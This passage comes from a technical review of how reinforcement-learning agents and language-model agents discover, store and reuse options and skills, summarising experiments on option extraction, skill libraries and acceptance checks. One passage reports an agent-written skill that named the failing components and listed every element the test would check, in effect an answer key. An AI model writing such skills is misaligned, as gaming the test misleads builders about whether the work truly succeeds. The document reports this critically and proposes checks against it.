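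Garcia and colleagues tested whether options learned on some tasks speed up learning on others, using a 40 × 40 grid with four rooms, where one move in ten goes in the wrong direction. They made 30 tasks with different starts and goals, learned four options from one good trajectory in each of six tasks, and then trained a learner on the other 24. It learned much faster with the options than with single moves. With options from two earlier methods, eigenoptions and option-critic, the learner did not reach an optimal policy. Garcia and colleagues suggest that those options mostly lead from room to room, so in a large room the agent may walk out again before it finds the goal. In a smaller version of the grid, they found no clear difference between the methods.

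Garcia and colleagues also tried two Atari games, Breakout and Amidar, with three variants of each game for finding options and five for testing. The variants differed in the starting position, the scale of the reward and the number of frames skipped after each action. The options sped up early learning but did not necessarily lead to a better final policy. One Breakout option caught the ball after it bounced off the left wall but did not help with balls from the right. The weight $\lambda_2$ had to increase from 100 in the grid to 5,000 in the games, and they say that tuning the weights is hard in complex environments.

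### Training options so that only the high-level policy changes

Options that fit past solutions may still be awkward building blocks for new ones. Kuric and van Hoof (2022), in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning*, optimise directly for how well the agent does after a little practice on a task. Their method, FAMP, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training task and reset the high-level policy so that it picks all options with equal probability.
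2. Let the agent play a few episodes and improve only the high-level policy, by a small number $L$ of gradient steps.
3. Measure the return after those steps, and change the options in the direction that would have made it higher.

If $G_M$ is the expected return on task $M$ and $\mu_j$ is the high-level policy after $j$ steps, this amounts to

$$\max_{\text{options}} \; \mathbb{E}_M\big[G_M(\text{options}, \mu_L)\big], \qquad \mu_{j+1} = \mu_j + \alpha \nabla_{\mu_j} G_M(\text{options}, \mu_j)$$

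where $\alpha$ is the size of a step. The objective discourages two common failures. If options stopped after every move, a few gradient steps would not be enough to string them together. If the agent used a single option for everything, it would do badly whenever two tasks need different moves in the same state.

In the first test, a taxi had to find a passenger and a destination on a small map without seeing where either was. Kuric and van Hoof used 48 combinations of start, passenger and destination for training and 12 others for testing. FAMP adapted faster than MLSH, an earlier method whose options all last a fixed number of steps. A learner that started from scratch on the test tasks overtook FAMP after about 200 episodes and ended at a return of −0.284, compared with −0.315 for FAMP. Each step reduces the return by 0.1, so the frozen options lengthened the average trip by about a third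 of a step.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through nine training mazes and then four new ones. FAMP again did best on the new mazes. PPO, a standard flat learner, needed about 1,000 episodes just to match MLSH, though Kuric and van Hoof expect that it would eventually match or overtake FAMP. Letting the options change along with the high-level policy during adaptation worked nearly as well as FAMP in the taxi task but was the worst of all the meta-learning methods in the mazes.

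These figures cover only the episodes on the new task. They exclude the training that produced the options, which continued until performance stopped improving or for up to a week. That much training is not worthwhile for 12 taxi trips or four mazes.

### Taking a trained network apart

*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) gives a method for extracting options from a trained policy network, even one that nobody designed for reuse. The method needs neurons with a piecewise-linear output, such as the common ReLU neuron, which computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron is therefore either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$.

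Take their example of a policy with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons and two actions. The first neuron outputs $\max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2 + 1)$ and the second $\max(0, z_2)$, where $z_2$ is another weighted sum of the inputs. The network picks the first action with probability $\sigma(1 - n_1 + n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two outputs and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once it is clear which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula:

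| First neuron | Second neuron | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ |
| on | off | $\sigma(-2x_1 - x_2)$ |
| off | on | $\sigma(1 + z_2)$ |
| on | on | $\sigma(z_2 - 2x_1 - x_2)$ |

The network is therefore equivalent to a tree. The root tests whether the first neuron is on, the next level tests the second, and each leaf holds one of the four formulas. Every node defines a policy, because the subtree rooted there maps any input to an action. If the first action is "east", the top row of the table is a policy that always favors east. The full network used this policy only in states where both neurons were off, but as a separate sub-policy it can be used in any state.

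A sub-policy fixes some neurons as on and others as off, and leaves the rest free to respond to the input. That gives three possibilities per neuron, so a network with $d$ hidden neurons contains $3^d$ sub-policies. The two-neuron example has 9, a network with six neurons has 729, and one with 20 has about 3.5 billion. Alikhasi and Lelis trained policies with six hidden neurons so they could check every sub-policy.

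A sub-policy by itself chooses only one action. Running it in a loop for a fixed number of steps turns it into an option, and each loop length, up to the length of the longest known solution, gives a separate option. The "always east" sub-policy in a four-step loop is the macro-action from the break-even calculation. Other sub-policies still react to the state while the loop runs.

### Choosing options with the Levin loss

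This produces thousands of candidates, most of them useless. To choose among them, Alikhasi and Lelis use the Levin loss, an estimate of how many steps a policy $\pi$ needs before it happens to reproduce a known solution $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{T}, \pi) = \frac{|\mathcal{T}|}{\prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{T}} \pi(s,a)}$$

The product is the probability that one attempt follows the whole solution. The expected number of attempts is one divided by that probability, and each attempt takes $|\mathcal{T}|$ steps. The loss uses a policy $\pi$ that picks all actions and options with equal probability, because a newly initialised network behaves roughly like that. With $|A|$ basic actions, $n$ options and a solution that takes at least $m$ decisions, the loss becomes $|\mathcal{T}| \times (|A|+n)^m$.

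Suppose a solution passes through six states, $s_0$ to $s_5$, and there are two basic actions. Option 1 covers the stretch from $s_0$ to $s_2$, and option 2 the stretch from $s_1$ to $s_4$. Alikhasi and Lelis work out the case with a choice probability of 0.25, which corresponds to having both options, and take the length to be 6:

| Options available | Choices per decision | Decisions needed | Levin loss |
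|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | $6 \times 2^5 = 192$ |
| Option 1 | 3 | 4 | $6 \times 3^4 = 486$ |
| Option 2 | 3 | 3 | $6 \times 3^3 = 162$ |
| Both | 4 | 3 | $6 \times 4^3 = 384$ |

Option 2 lowers the loss because it saves two decisions. Option 1 saves only one, which isn't enough to make up for the extra choice. The two options overlap, so the agent can't use both on the way to $s_5$, and adding option 1 to option 2 raises the loss. The greedy selection algorithm adds whichever option lowers the loss most and stops when none does, so here it would select only option 2. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard.

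The logarithm of this loss is nearly the exploration difficulty from the break-even calculation, if only the shortest solution is counted. But Alikhasi and Lelis add up the losses over several tasks, not their logarithms. This is stricter than averaging the logarithms because the largest loss dominates the sum, so an option has to help with the hardest solutions, or at least not make them harder to find.

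They also score each option only on solutions to tasks other than the one it came from, because a loop around the complete policy for one task would reproduce that task's solution in a single decision.

### Results in two grid worlds

The first test used MiniGrid, where the agent sees a 5 × 5 area in front of it and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Alikhasi and Lelis trained policies on three 9 × 9 grids with one wall each. They then gave the extracted options to a new learner in three 19 × 19 grids, each with four rooms and a reward only at the goal. The goal was in the same room as the agent, a neighbouring room or a room further away.

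PPO without options failed to learn a good policy in these grids. Several methods did well when the goal was in the same room, including one that looped the complete policies instead of their parts. When the goal was furthest away, only the agent with decomposed options learned an optimal policy. In one solution, the options cut the number of decisions from 39 to 10.

In the second test, ComboGrid, the agent has to press four buttons in the right order to move one cell. These sequences stay the same across tasks, so they are obvious sub-programs to find. On the 3 × 3 grid, most methods performed about the same. On the 4 × 4 grid, the decomposed options and the loops around complete policies were faster than the rest, and on the 6 × 6 grid the decomposed options were the fastest. Some of the decomposed options came close to the four-button sequences.

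Alikhasi and Lelis ran every method 30 times and discarded the worst six runs before computing the averages and confidence intervals for their learning curves, so the curves can't show how often a method fails. They treated all methods the same way, so this doesn't necessarily favour theirs. The results also depend on small networks. Searching every sub-policy is infeasible for the larger networks that most agents now use, and the experiments don't show that a partial search would find equally good options.

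### Frozen, adapted, or used only to collect data

Once the learner has its options, it can freeze them or keep training them on the new task. Freezing them and training a new high-level policy on top preserves their abilities but limits the agent to combinations of existing behaviour. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes this limit as one of coverage, because a task outside the available skills needs new behaviour, however efficiently the learner selects among the old ones. Continuing to train the old network on the new task removes the limit but can overwrite its earlier abilities.

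Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train a high-level policy and its sub-policies together. In their method, HiPPO, the high-level policy picks one of six sub-policies and runs it for a random number of steps, between 5 and 15 in most of the experiments. The algorithm then updates both levels from the same experience and limits how much each update can change them.

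Experiments compared frozen and adapted sub-policies on new tasks that the old sub-policies did not quite fit. In one task, simulated robots had to collect apples and avoid bombs using six sub-policies trained to move as far as possible, but the new task penalized speed. In another, the robots had to jump over walls using sub-policies learned on flat ground. The agents with frozen and adapted sub-policies improved at the same rate at first, but the agent with adapted sub-policies reached a higher final score. It also did better than an agent that learned from scratch.

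*SkillS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) uses the old skills only to gather experience. A scheduler picks a frozen skill and the number of steps to run it for, while a new flat policy learns from everything the robot does, whichever skill is in control. The scheduler can also pick the new policy, and in one experiment it began choosing the new policy more often than the old skills after about 2,000 episodes. In the end, the new policy runs alone, without the old skills.

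The main test was a sequence of tasks for a simulated robot arm: lift a block, stack two blocks, build a pyramid, and stack three. Skills learned on each task were reused on the harder ones, and the robot got a reward only for success. SkillS was the only method that learned all of these tasks. The other methods included fine-tuning the old skills, choosing among frozen skills at every step, and penalising the new policy for straying from the old ones.

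Several further tests show where the gain came from:

- The new flat policy did better than the scheduler, even when the scheduler could call it. The gap was wider when the scheduler had only frozen skills.
- With one nearly optimal skill, all the methods learned about equally well. With several imperfect ones, SkillS alone succeeded, and it failed too if the scheduler had to choose again at every step.
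- A humanoid robot that had to score goals under changed physics, with a single earlier skill, did no better with SkillS than with the best of the other methods.

So the benefit came mainly from exploring in long, purposeful stretches. The method also needs skills relevant to the task, and it learned nothing when it had only irrelevant ones.

### Robots that learn from camera images

*On the Benefits of Pixel-Based Hierarchical Policies for Task Generalization* (Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compares a hierarchical agent, Director, with a flat one, DreamerV3. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will see next, and train on its predictions. In Director, a high-level policy, the manager, sets a goal every eight steps, and a low-level policy, the worker, tries to reach it.

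On the training tasks, the hierarchy helped only sometimes. Four-legged robots learned twice as fast with it when they had to walk at speeds between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning was about equally fast with and without the hierarchy when two-legged robots had to walk at speeds between 1 and 3, and similar when a four-legged robot had to reach a green ball in a 5 × 5 box.

Cristea-Platon and colleagues then changed the tasks without further training. When they asked for speeds from standing still up to 8 for two legs and up to 5 for four, the hierarchical agent did consistently better outside the training range. For the ball task, they replaced the reward for getting closer with a constant penalty until the robot touched the ball, and moved it to larger spaces:

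| Test | Flat agent | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 box, balls reached per episode | 12 | 29.5 |
| 9 × 9 box, balls reached per episode | 3 | 14 |
| L-shaped maze, success (steps taken) | 90% (1,500) | 100% (800) |
| S-shaped maze, success (steps taken) | 0% | 60% (1,200) |

The first row shows scores in the training box, where the two agents had learned equally well. Only the reward had changed, but the flat agent scored less than half as much as the hierarchical one. The world model takes the reward as an input, so the flat agent may have been using it to steer and ignoring the ball. If so, part of its trouble in the mazes comes from the missing signal rather than the new layout.

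The last test measured how many steps of further training each agent needed to solve the S-shaped maze:

| Starting point | Parts that train on the maze | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, from scratch | everything | 1,560,000 |
| Hierarchical, from scratch | everything | 1,920,000 |
| Flat, pretrained | everything | 660,000 |
| Hierarchical, pretrained | world model and manager | 220,000 |
| Hierarchical, pretrained | world model, manager and goal encoder | 430,000 |
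| Hierarchical, pretrained | everything, including the worker | 960,000 |

The hierarchical agent was the fastest to learn when its pretrained walking policy (the worker) stayed frozen. It learned more slowly than the flat agent when all of its parts were trained, whether the worker started pretrained or from scratch. The speedup therefore came from not having to relearn how to walk, and it depended on keeping the walking policy frozen.

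Frozen skills did worse with HiPPO, but the tasks were different. The robot in the maze needed exactly the walking it already had, while the apple collectors had learned to run and now had to go slowly. Freezing suits a new task that only changes where the agent has to go, but skills are better adapted if the agent has to move differently. If the builder can't tell in advance which change a new task will bring, it is safer to use the frozen skills to collect data for a new policy, though that policy must then be learned in full.

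The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, since Director and DreamerV3 are separate systems with their own default settings. Cristea-Platon and colleagues varied how long the manager kept a goal. Eight steps worked best, but the hierarchical agent outperformed the flat one at every length, so some of its advantage may come from other differences between the two systems.

Whether HiPPO handles changed physics better than flat PPO depends on the measure. Li, Florensa and colleagues altered the robots' mass, joint damping, inertia or friction after training. HiPPO with random commitment times scored higher than PPO in all eight cases. However, it lost a larger share of its original score than PPO did in seven of them. HiPPO had scored much higher before the changes and kept part of its lead, but it was not more robust.

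### Where option discovery stands

Klissarov and colleagues sort discovery methods by where the structure comes from: the agent's own experience, existing datasets, or a pretrained model such as a language model. Most methods first give each option its own objective, such as reaching a doorway, and then train a policy to achieve it. Existing data and pretrained models reduce the work of discovery because the agent doesn't have to find all the structure by itself.

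Even well-known results about discovered options need careful interpretation. Option-critic, which learns options while it learns a task, became a standard method partly because it solved a four-room grid faster with more options. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) repeated the experiment with 350 random seeds and found another explanation for the speedup. The policy inside each option commits to the first action that looks good in a state and then almost never tries another. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about three fifths of states. Adding options doesn't fix this, but it makes it less likely that all of them are stuck in the same state. The share of states where every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

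In one test, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then continued with and without some random actions inside the options. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal afterwards, with those random actions switched off:

| Number of options | Without random actions in training | With random actions in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
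| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With enough exploration, a single option did as well as eight had done without it. In another version of the grid, forcing every option to stop after one step made almost no difference, with eight options needing 122.5 steps compared with 117.4 when they could run longer. So the gain from more options did not come from longer actions. These results are for one algorithm with its original settings on a single task. They show that an agent can improve as its library grows for reasons unrelated to reuse, but not that options are useless in general.

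The most promising recent result comes from a different family of methods. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that finds options from screen images while it plays. It learns features that change slowly as the agent moves around. In a row of rooms, for example, such a feature might rise steadily from the first room to the last, since crossing them all takes a long time. Each feature gives two options, one that increases it and one that decreases it, and in this example they would take the agent through the doors in either direction. Wayfarer needs no reward from the game to learn these options, so it can explore before it has scored a point.

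Wayfarer then uses its options much as SkillS does. It stores an option in its memory only at the step where it chose that option, and at every other step it stores the single action it took. The agent thus learns to do with single actions what it first did with options. It seems to rely on options at the edge of familiar territory and on single actions elsewhere, which also helps because the options keep changing as the features improve.

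On ten of the hardest Atari games, Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far for agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the same settings for every game. The largest gains were in games that need long exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Options that Wayfarer found in one part of an environment also worked in parts it had not yet seen. Because this reuse happens within one environment, the agent can discover an option and benefit from it in the same run, without the long separate practice phase that the taxi and maze options needed. The results leave open how well such options would transfer to a different game.

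## Keeping harmful sub-programs out of the library

All the extraction methods so far can store sub-programs that make later tasks harder. The cause may be too many choices, a poor fit or wrong content, and each shows up differently in the records of an agent's runs. The table gives examples for the robot in its row of rooms:

| Problem | Example | What the builder sees |
|---|---|---|
| Too many choices | The library holds 200 correct walking routines | Tasks take longer as the library grows, even when the solution uses none of them |
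| Poor fit | `walk_to_next_door` heads east in a building whose exits are on the west side | The sub-program still works on its old tasks, but new tasks go worse when the robot calls it |
| Wrong content | `fetch(object)` stops one cell short of the object | Runs that call it fail in the same way each time, often on the original task too |

To tell these apart, the builder needs to log which sub-programs each run calls and also run the same task without the library.

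### Forgetting in a library of thousands

Extra choices cause the utility problem that slowed down planners in the 1980s. *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) studied this problem in libraries that grew over as many as 20,000 tasks. Its system, Forgetgol, learns programs made of logical rules, such as "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B". It builds each rule by filling the slots in a template with names from its library. The template for the grandparent rule is "P(A,B) if Q(A,C) and R(C,B)", where P, Q and R are the slots.

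With $m$ templates, $p$ names, at most $j$ conditions per rule and $n$ rules in the program, the number of possible programs is at most

$$(m\,p^{\,j+1})^n$$

For each rule, the learner picks a template and fills up to $j+1$ slots with one of $p$ names each. Keeping only a share $r$ of the names multiplies the number of possible programs with $n$ rules by $r^{(j+1)n}$. For a program of three rules with two conditions each, dropping half the names divides the search space by $2^9 = 512$.

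The learner must not drop a name that the solution needs, and Cropper proves that finding the smallest sufficient set of names is NP-hard. Forgetgol therefore uses one of two simpler rules. Under both, it keeps a forgotten program's code, because other programs may call it, but stops using that program's name in new programs.

- The first rule removes duplicates. Forgetgol replaces each invented name in a program with its definition and checks whether the result matches a program it already has. If two errands both produced "east, then east" under different names, it keeps one of the names.
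- The second rule is statistical. Forgetgol estimates a name's chance of being useful from the share of stored rules that use it, and compares the expected size of the search with and without the name.

Cropper tested both rules on two sets of tasks. In the first, a robot in a 6 × 6 space had to move itself and a ball from one arrangement to another. In the second, the learner had to build a given Lego structure on a board with six positions. Each task had one example, and the learner had 60 seconds per task for each program length.

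When Forgetgol removed duplicates, it solved every task in both sets. On the robot tasks, a version that kept every program did almost as well, losing less than 1% after 8,000 tasks, though by 20,000 it took twice as long to learn. This version had saved so many programs that it could nearly always reuse one and rarely needed more than two rules. On the Lego tasks, its results got much worse after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it solved only about 80% and took three times as long as the version without duplicates.

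The statistical rule did no better than remembering everything, because it forgot almost nothing. In a library of 1,000 names, one more name enlarges the search for the three-rule program above by about 0.9%, so a 1% chance of reuse justifies keeping it. But the rule is applied to each name separately, and adding 1,000 names would make the search 512 times as large.

Cropper also ran a learner that kept nothing from earlier tasks, but only on a smaller set of robot tasks. This learner did not improve as the number of tasks grew, while the versions with a library did. It cannot benefit from more tasks, so the gap would probably persist beyond 10,000 tasks. The scores count the tasks for which a learner found a program, and Cropper did not test whether those programs also work on new examples. Removing duplicates has no effect if no two learned programs are identical.

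### More flexible options, lower scores

An agent can also have too many choices when it has no list of skills. H2O2, from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023), learns its skills while it learns its tasks. Its high-level policy picks either a single action or a goal, which is a list of 32 numbers representing a situation that a low-level policy then tries to reach. On eight difficult first-person tasks with rare rewards, H2O2 did about as well as a strong non-hierarchical baseline.

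Avila Pires and colleagues then varied how flexible the options were. A training penalty limits how much the goals can differ, and they tried five strengths, from practically no limit to one so strong that the numbers representing a goal barely depended on the situation they stood for. The agent with the strongest penalty, and so the least varied options, did best. The score was lower with 16 or 48 numbers per goal than with 32.

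Longer options also hurt the agent, which did best when an option could last at most 7 steps, worse at 16 and worst at 32. With the limit at 32, it chose invalid goals for about half of the first two billion frames. Avila Pires and colleagues suspect a vicious circle in which a high-level policy that chooses badly produces poor data, and the low-level policy learns poor options from it. A builder can look for this problem by counting options that stop after one step or run until the time limit.

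Frequent calls don't by themselves show that a sub-program helps. When Avila Pires and colleagues gave distant rewards less weight in training their agent, H2O2, it used options more and scored lower. H2O2 learns its options from scratch, so these results are better evidence about learning with a wide choice of options than about using a library of finished ones.

### A useless skill against a missing one

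A skill that works perfectly can still be irrelevant to the task. Matthews, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this hurts compared with lacking a useful skill. They built eight tasks from the dungeon game NetHack and trained a separate policy, a "teacher", for each of 16 skills, such as picking up an item or putting on armour. An agent without skills made no progress on the tasks. Three methods used the teachers:

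- With options, the high-level policy picks one teacher at every step and the agent does what that teacher would do. The teachers stay frozen.
- With kickstarting, the agent has its own policy and chooses its own actions. During training, it pays a penalty for differing from the average of the teachers.
- Hierarchical kickstarting does the same with a weighted average, and a second network learns which teachers to weight most in each situation.

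With exactly the right teachers for each task, the three methods reached average success rates of 32%, 41% and 56%. Matthews and colleagues repeated six of the tasks, once with a useless teacher added and once with a useful teacher removed. The agent with options did only slightly worse with the extra teacher but much worse with one missing. Both kickstarting methods, by contrast, did better with a useful teacher missing than with a useless one added.

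The methods differ in what the agent can do without a teacher. An agent that acts only through frozen options cannot learn the missing behaviour, but it can learn to ignore a useless option. A kickstarted agent can learn the missing behaviour from the reward, but a useless teacher pulls its exploration in the wrong direction. Matthews and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it separately. The experiment also changed only one teacher at a time on six tasks, so it doesn't show how the effects grow with the size of the library.

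With the extra teacher, hierarchical kickstarting earned no reward on one task, which required unlocking a door and crossing lava, even though the agent matched the mixture of teachers almost perfectly. Matthews and colleagues suspect that the agent and the second network had settled on the same few skills before finding the reward. A builder who sees close imitation but no successes should check the skills before training for longer.

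One of the 16 skills did not fit its task. The teacher for walking blind had trained with a potion that causes blindness, but in the task the agent blindfolds itself with a towel. The game displays the two differently, so the training did not carry over. Hierarchical kickstarting learned to ignore this teacher and still solved the task. The mismatch was visible in its weights, which favoured a different teacher when the blind-walking skill should have been useful.

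### Skills that agents write for themselves

Language-model agents can also act without their skills, so irrelevant material can mislead them in a similar way. The skills may also be wrong, and a mistake in a written note doesn't cause a crash. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of skills in *SkillsBench*, using 87 professional tasks with automatic tests, such as analysing financial filings or estimating flood risk. They ran 18 combinations of a language model and the software that operates it, three times per task.

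Skills curated by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. This doesn't show how much a typical skill helps, because the curated skills came from the top quarter by quality and the researchers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference.

Even these skills lowered the average on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues read the records and found that some skills prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked, some replaced a better strategy that the agent would have used anyway, and some sent the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The largest loss was only 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 attempts on that task, so some of the 13 losses may be due to chance.

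Larger collections of skills and longer skill texts also seemed to help less. The gain was 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills and 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. On the five tasks with the longest skill texts, it was 0.7 points. These figures come from different tasks, so the amount of material may not be the cause.

In three setups, Li, Liu and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills. One session received the task with an instruction to write reusable skills and not to solve it. A second session then tried the task with only those skills. The table shows success rates in percent:

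| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the agents' scores by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated ones raised them by 18.2 to 24.8. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points and curated ones raised them by 16.2. The newer results are missing a few attempts with self-written skills, but counting all of them as successes would raise the scores by only 1 to 3 points.

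To find out why, Li, Liu and colleagues read a dozen runs with extreme results. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents never opened the skills in 10 of the 12 runs they checked. With Claude Code, the two sessions shared the same working environment, and in one case the writing used up the whole attempt. Unopened skills explain why an agent gains nothing from them, but not why it does worse than without skills, so the cause of much of the loss remains unclear.

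Other runs failed because the agent trusted a bad skill. In a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written skill contained a script whose limits were too loose to catch implausible results, and it left out a cross-check that the curated skill included. In another task, the skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and converted the units, which made the computed mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed that task's test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so that failure was partly due to an ambiguous task.

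The clearest success of a self-written skill came on a task to fix a web page, where the agent always succeeded with its own skill and never with the curated one. But the agent's skill named the exact components at fault and listed every element the test would check, so it was an answer key for that one task. A builder who tested it only on that task would have accepted it.

The agents in this experiment wrote their skills before solving any tasks, so the results don't show what happens when skills come from experience. Each skill was written for a single task, like the whole-task skills that lowered success in Feng and colleagues' study.

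### Skills distilled from experience

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had an agent attempt a set of training tasks, gave the records to a second model that wrote a skill from them, and then tested the agent with the skill on new tasks of the same kind. They tested all 150 combinations of five kinds of task, six agents and five skill-writing models. The skill helped in 75% of the combinations and hurt in 25%. On household tasks in ALFWorld, it hurt in 47%.

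Skills written from records of failed attempts alone did worst, and the best mix of successes and failures depended on the kind of task. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 performed best but wrote the least helpful skills, while the small Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful ones.

Reading skills was a poor way to predict which would work better, so it could not replace testing them. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same agent and kind of task and asked which skill in each pair would work better. It was right for 46.4% of 151 pairs, no better than chance. When the two skills' actual performance differed by at least five points, it picked the better one only 15.8% of the time.

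The judgments improved to 73.8% once GPT-5.4 looked for three features: descriptions of how things fail, instructions concrete enough to act on, and a list of risky actions to avoid. Huang and colleagues had derived these features by comparing good and bad skills from the same experiments, so that figure is probably too high for new skills. In a fairer test, they told the writing models to aim for these features, and the resulting skills did better in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 points on average. Asking instead for clear, complete and well-structured skills made them worse by 0.59 points on average.

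### Testing behaviour before acceptance

If the text of a skill says so little about its value, the builder has to run it. SkillCommit, a system by He and Yang (2026), in *SkillCommit*, makes every addition to the library pass such a test. It works in three stages:

1. When the agent fails a task, a model that can see the correct answer writes a short correction, called a patch. The agent retries the same task with only the patch as help. If it fails three times with successive versions, the system discards the patch. It also rejects patches that contain the answer.
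2. The system looks for patches or existing skills with similar wording, and tries each on the tasks the others came from. It considers merging them only if they work on enough of each other's tasks and a language model judges that they rely on the same mechanism.
3. A model writes a general skill to replace the group. The agent then retries every task the group came from. If all succeed, the skill enters the library. If only some succeed, the system narrows the skill to those tasks and tests it again, provided there are at least two or three of them. Otherwise it keeps the separate patches.

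The score in the second stage is the share of successful trials, and the system compares it with a fixed threshold. Suppose an existing skill covers four tasks, and a new patch comes from a fifth. If the skill solves the fifth task and the patch solves two of the other four, the score is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

He and Yang tested SkillCommit on six kinds of task, including airline and basketball contract rules, legal exemptions, and logic puzzles. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 68.2 without skills to 87.8. Six other methods for learning skills scored between 62.8 and 73.7, and three of them scored lower than the model did without skills.

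Removing each check in turn shows what it contributes. The basketball column gives the percentage of correct answers on 45 cases, and the legal column an accuracy score out of 100:

| Version | Basketball rules | Legal exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 71.1 | 96.0 |
| Patches not tested on their own task | 53.3 | 91.4 |
| Patches merged without trying them on each other's tasks | 42.2 | 88.9 |
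| Merged skills not tested | 48.9 | 89.1 |
| No skills | 28.9 | 86.3 |

Grouping had the largest effect on both tasks. He and Yang found basketball patches that were worded similarly but contained conflicting advice, and merging them removed conditions that the original corrections depended on.

On the airline tasks, SkillCommit and an older method, ExpeL, each corrected 24 of the agent's mistakes. But ExpeL also introduced eight mistakes on tasks the agent had got right without skills, while SkillCommit introduced none. Counting only corrected mistakes would make the two methods look equal.

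He and Yang did not report how much the results vary between runs, and they did not match the resources each method used to build its library. A skill that passes has been shown to work only on the tasks it was built from. SkillCommit needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, which these benchmarks provide.

Success is harder to judge in robotics. The best of 13 detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging whether a robot had succeeded, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs for robots (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). If a detector correctly identified 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and 30% of the candidate skills worked, about 41% of the skills it accepted would be faulty.

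### Revising skills until they beat the curated ones

SkillCommit filters what an agent learns from its mistakes, while *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) keeps revising a skill while watching how agents use it. An agent follows a written procedure for improving other skills. It studies the records of failed runs, writes one or two new versions, tests them and sends each to a reviewer. The reviewer sees the old and new versions, the reasons given for the change and the test evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning. It rejects a version that makes no substantive change, that agents never open, or that is unusable as written.

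The procedure is itself a skill, and the agent first improved it by applying it to itself, using a separate set of skills. During testing, the agents saw only each skill's name and description and had to decide whether to open the skill. Many self-written skills in *SkillsBench* had failed at this step.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex:

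| Skills | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written before the task | 42.9% |
| Curated by people | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ without improving the procedure first | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Self-written skills again did worse than no skills, though by only 2.6 points. Skill∞ did better than the curated skills overall, but most of its lead came from five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92% to their 40%. On the other 78 tasks, its lead was about 1.3 points. The curated skills were clearly better in cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%), natural science and finance, and in finance Skill∞ did slightly worse than no skills.

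Skill∞ also produced a separate skill for each task, using about 8.7 million input tokens per skill. The result shows that agents can write skills as good as human-written ones if they can test and revise them. It doesn't show that the skills would help on other tasks, or that 83 of them could share one library without interfering with each other.

### Using another model's library

A skill that passes its tests with one model may still fail with another. Huang and colleagues gave six agents two skills for spreadsheet tasks that GPT-5.4-mini had written, one from the records of GPT-5.4, the strongest agent on these tasks, and one from the records of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest. The first skill raised every agent's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The second gave smaller gains and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

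The records suggest that the effects differ because skills led GPT-5.4 to compute and check values in the form the tests required, while some of Qwen3.5-9B's skills led it to attempt complicated spreadsheet operations that it couldn't carry out reliably.

Small models can still gain a lot from another model's library. He and Yang gave Qwen3.5-9B two libraries built with SkillCommit, one by GPT-5.4 and one by the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across four kinds of task, the GPT-5.4 library raised Qwen3.5-9B's average by 20.8 points and the Qwen library raised it by 26.3. These gains are much larger than those Huang and colleagues found, but the tasks and how the libraries were built also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. The better library came from a model in the same family, but two libraries are too few to establish a general rule.

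### An order for the checks

The experiments support the following sequence, which starts with the cheapest checks. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Search the candidate for answers. Reject it if it contains the solution to its original task, or file names and values that occur only there. Such a skill will pass later checks on that task for the wrong reason.
2. Replace the names it calls with their definitions and compare it with the library. Drop it if the library already has the same program. For written skills, similar wording is only a reason to look closer, since similar notes can give conflicting advice.
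3. Run the original task again with the candidate as the only addition. Allow a few revisions, then reject it.
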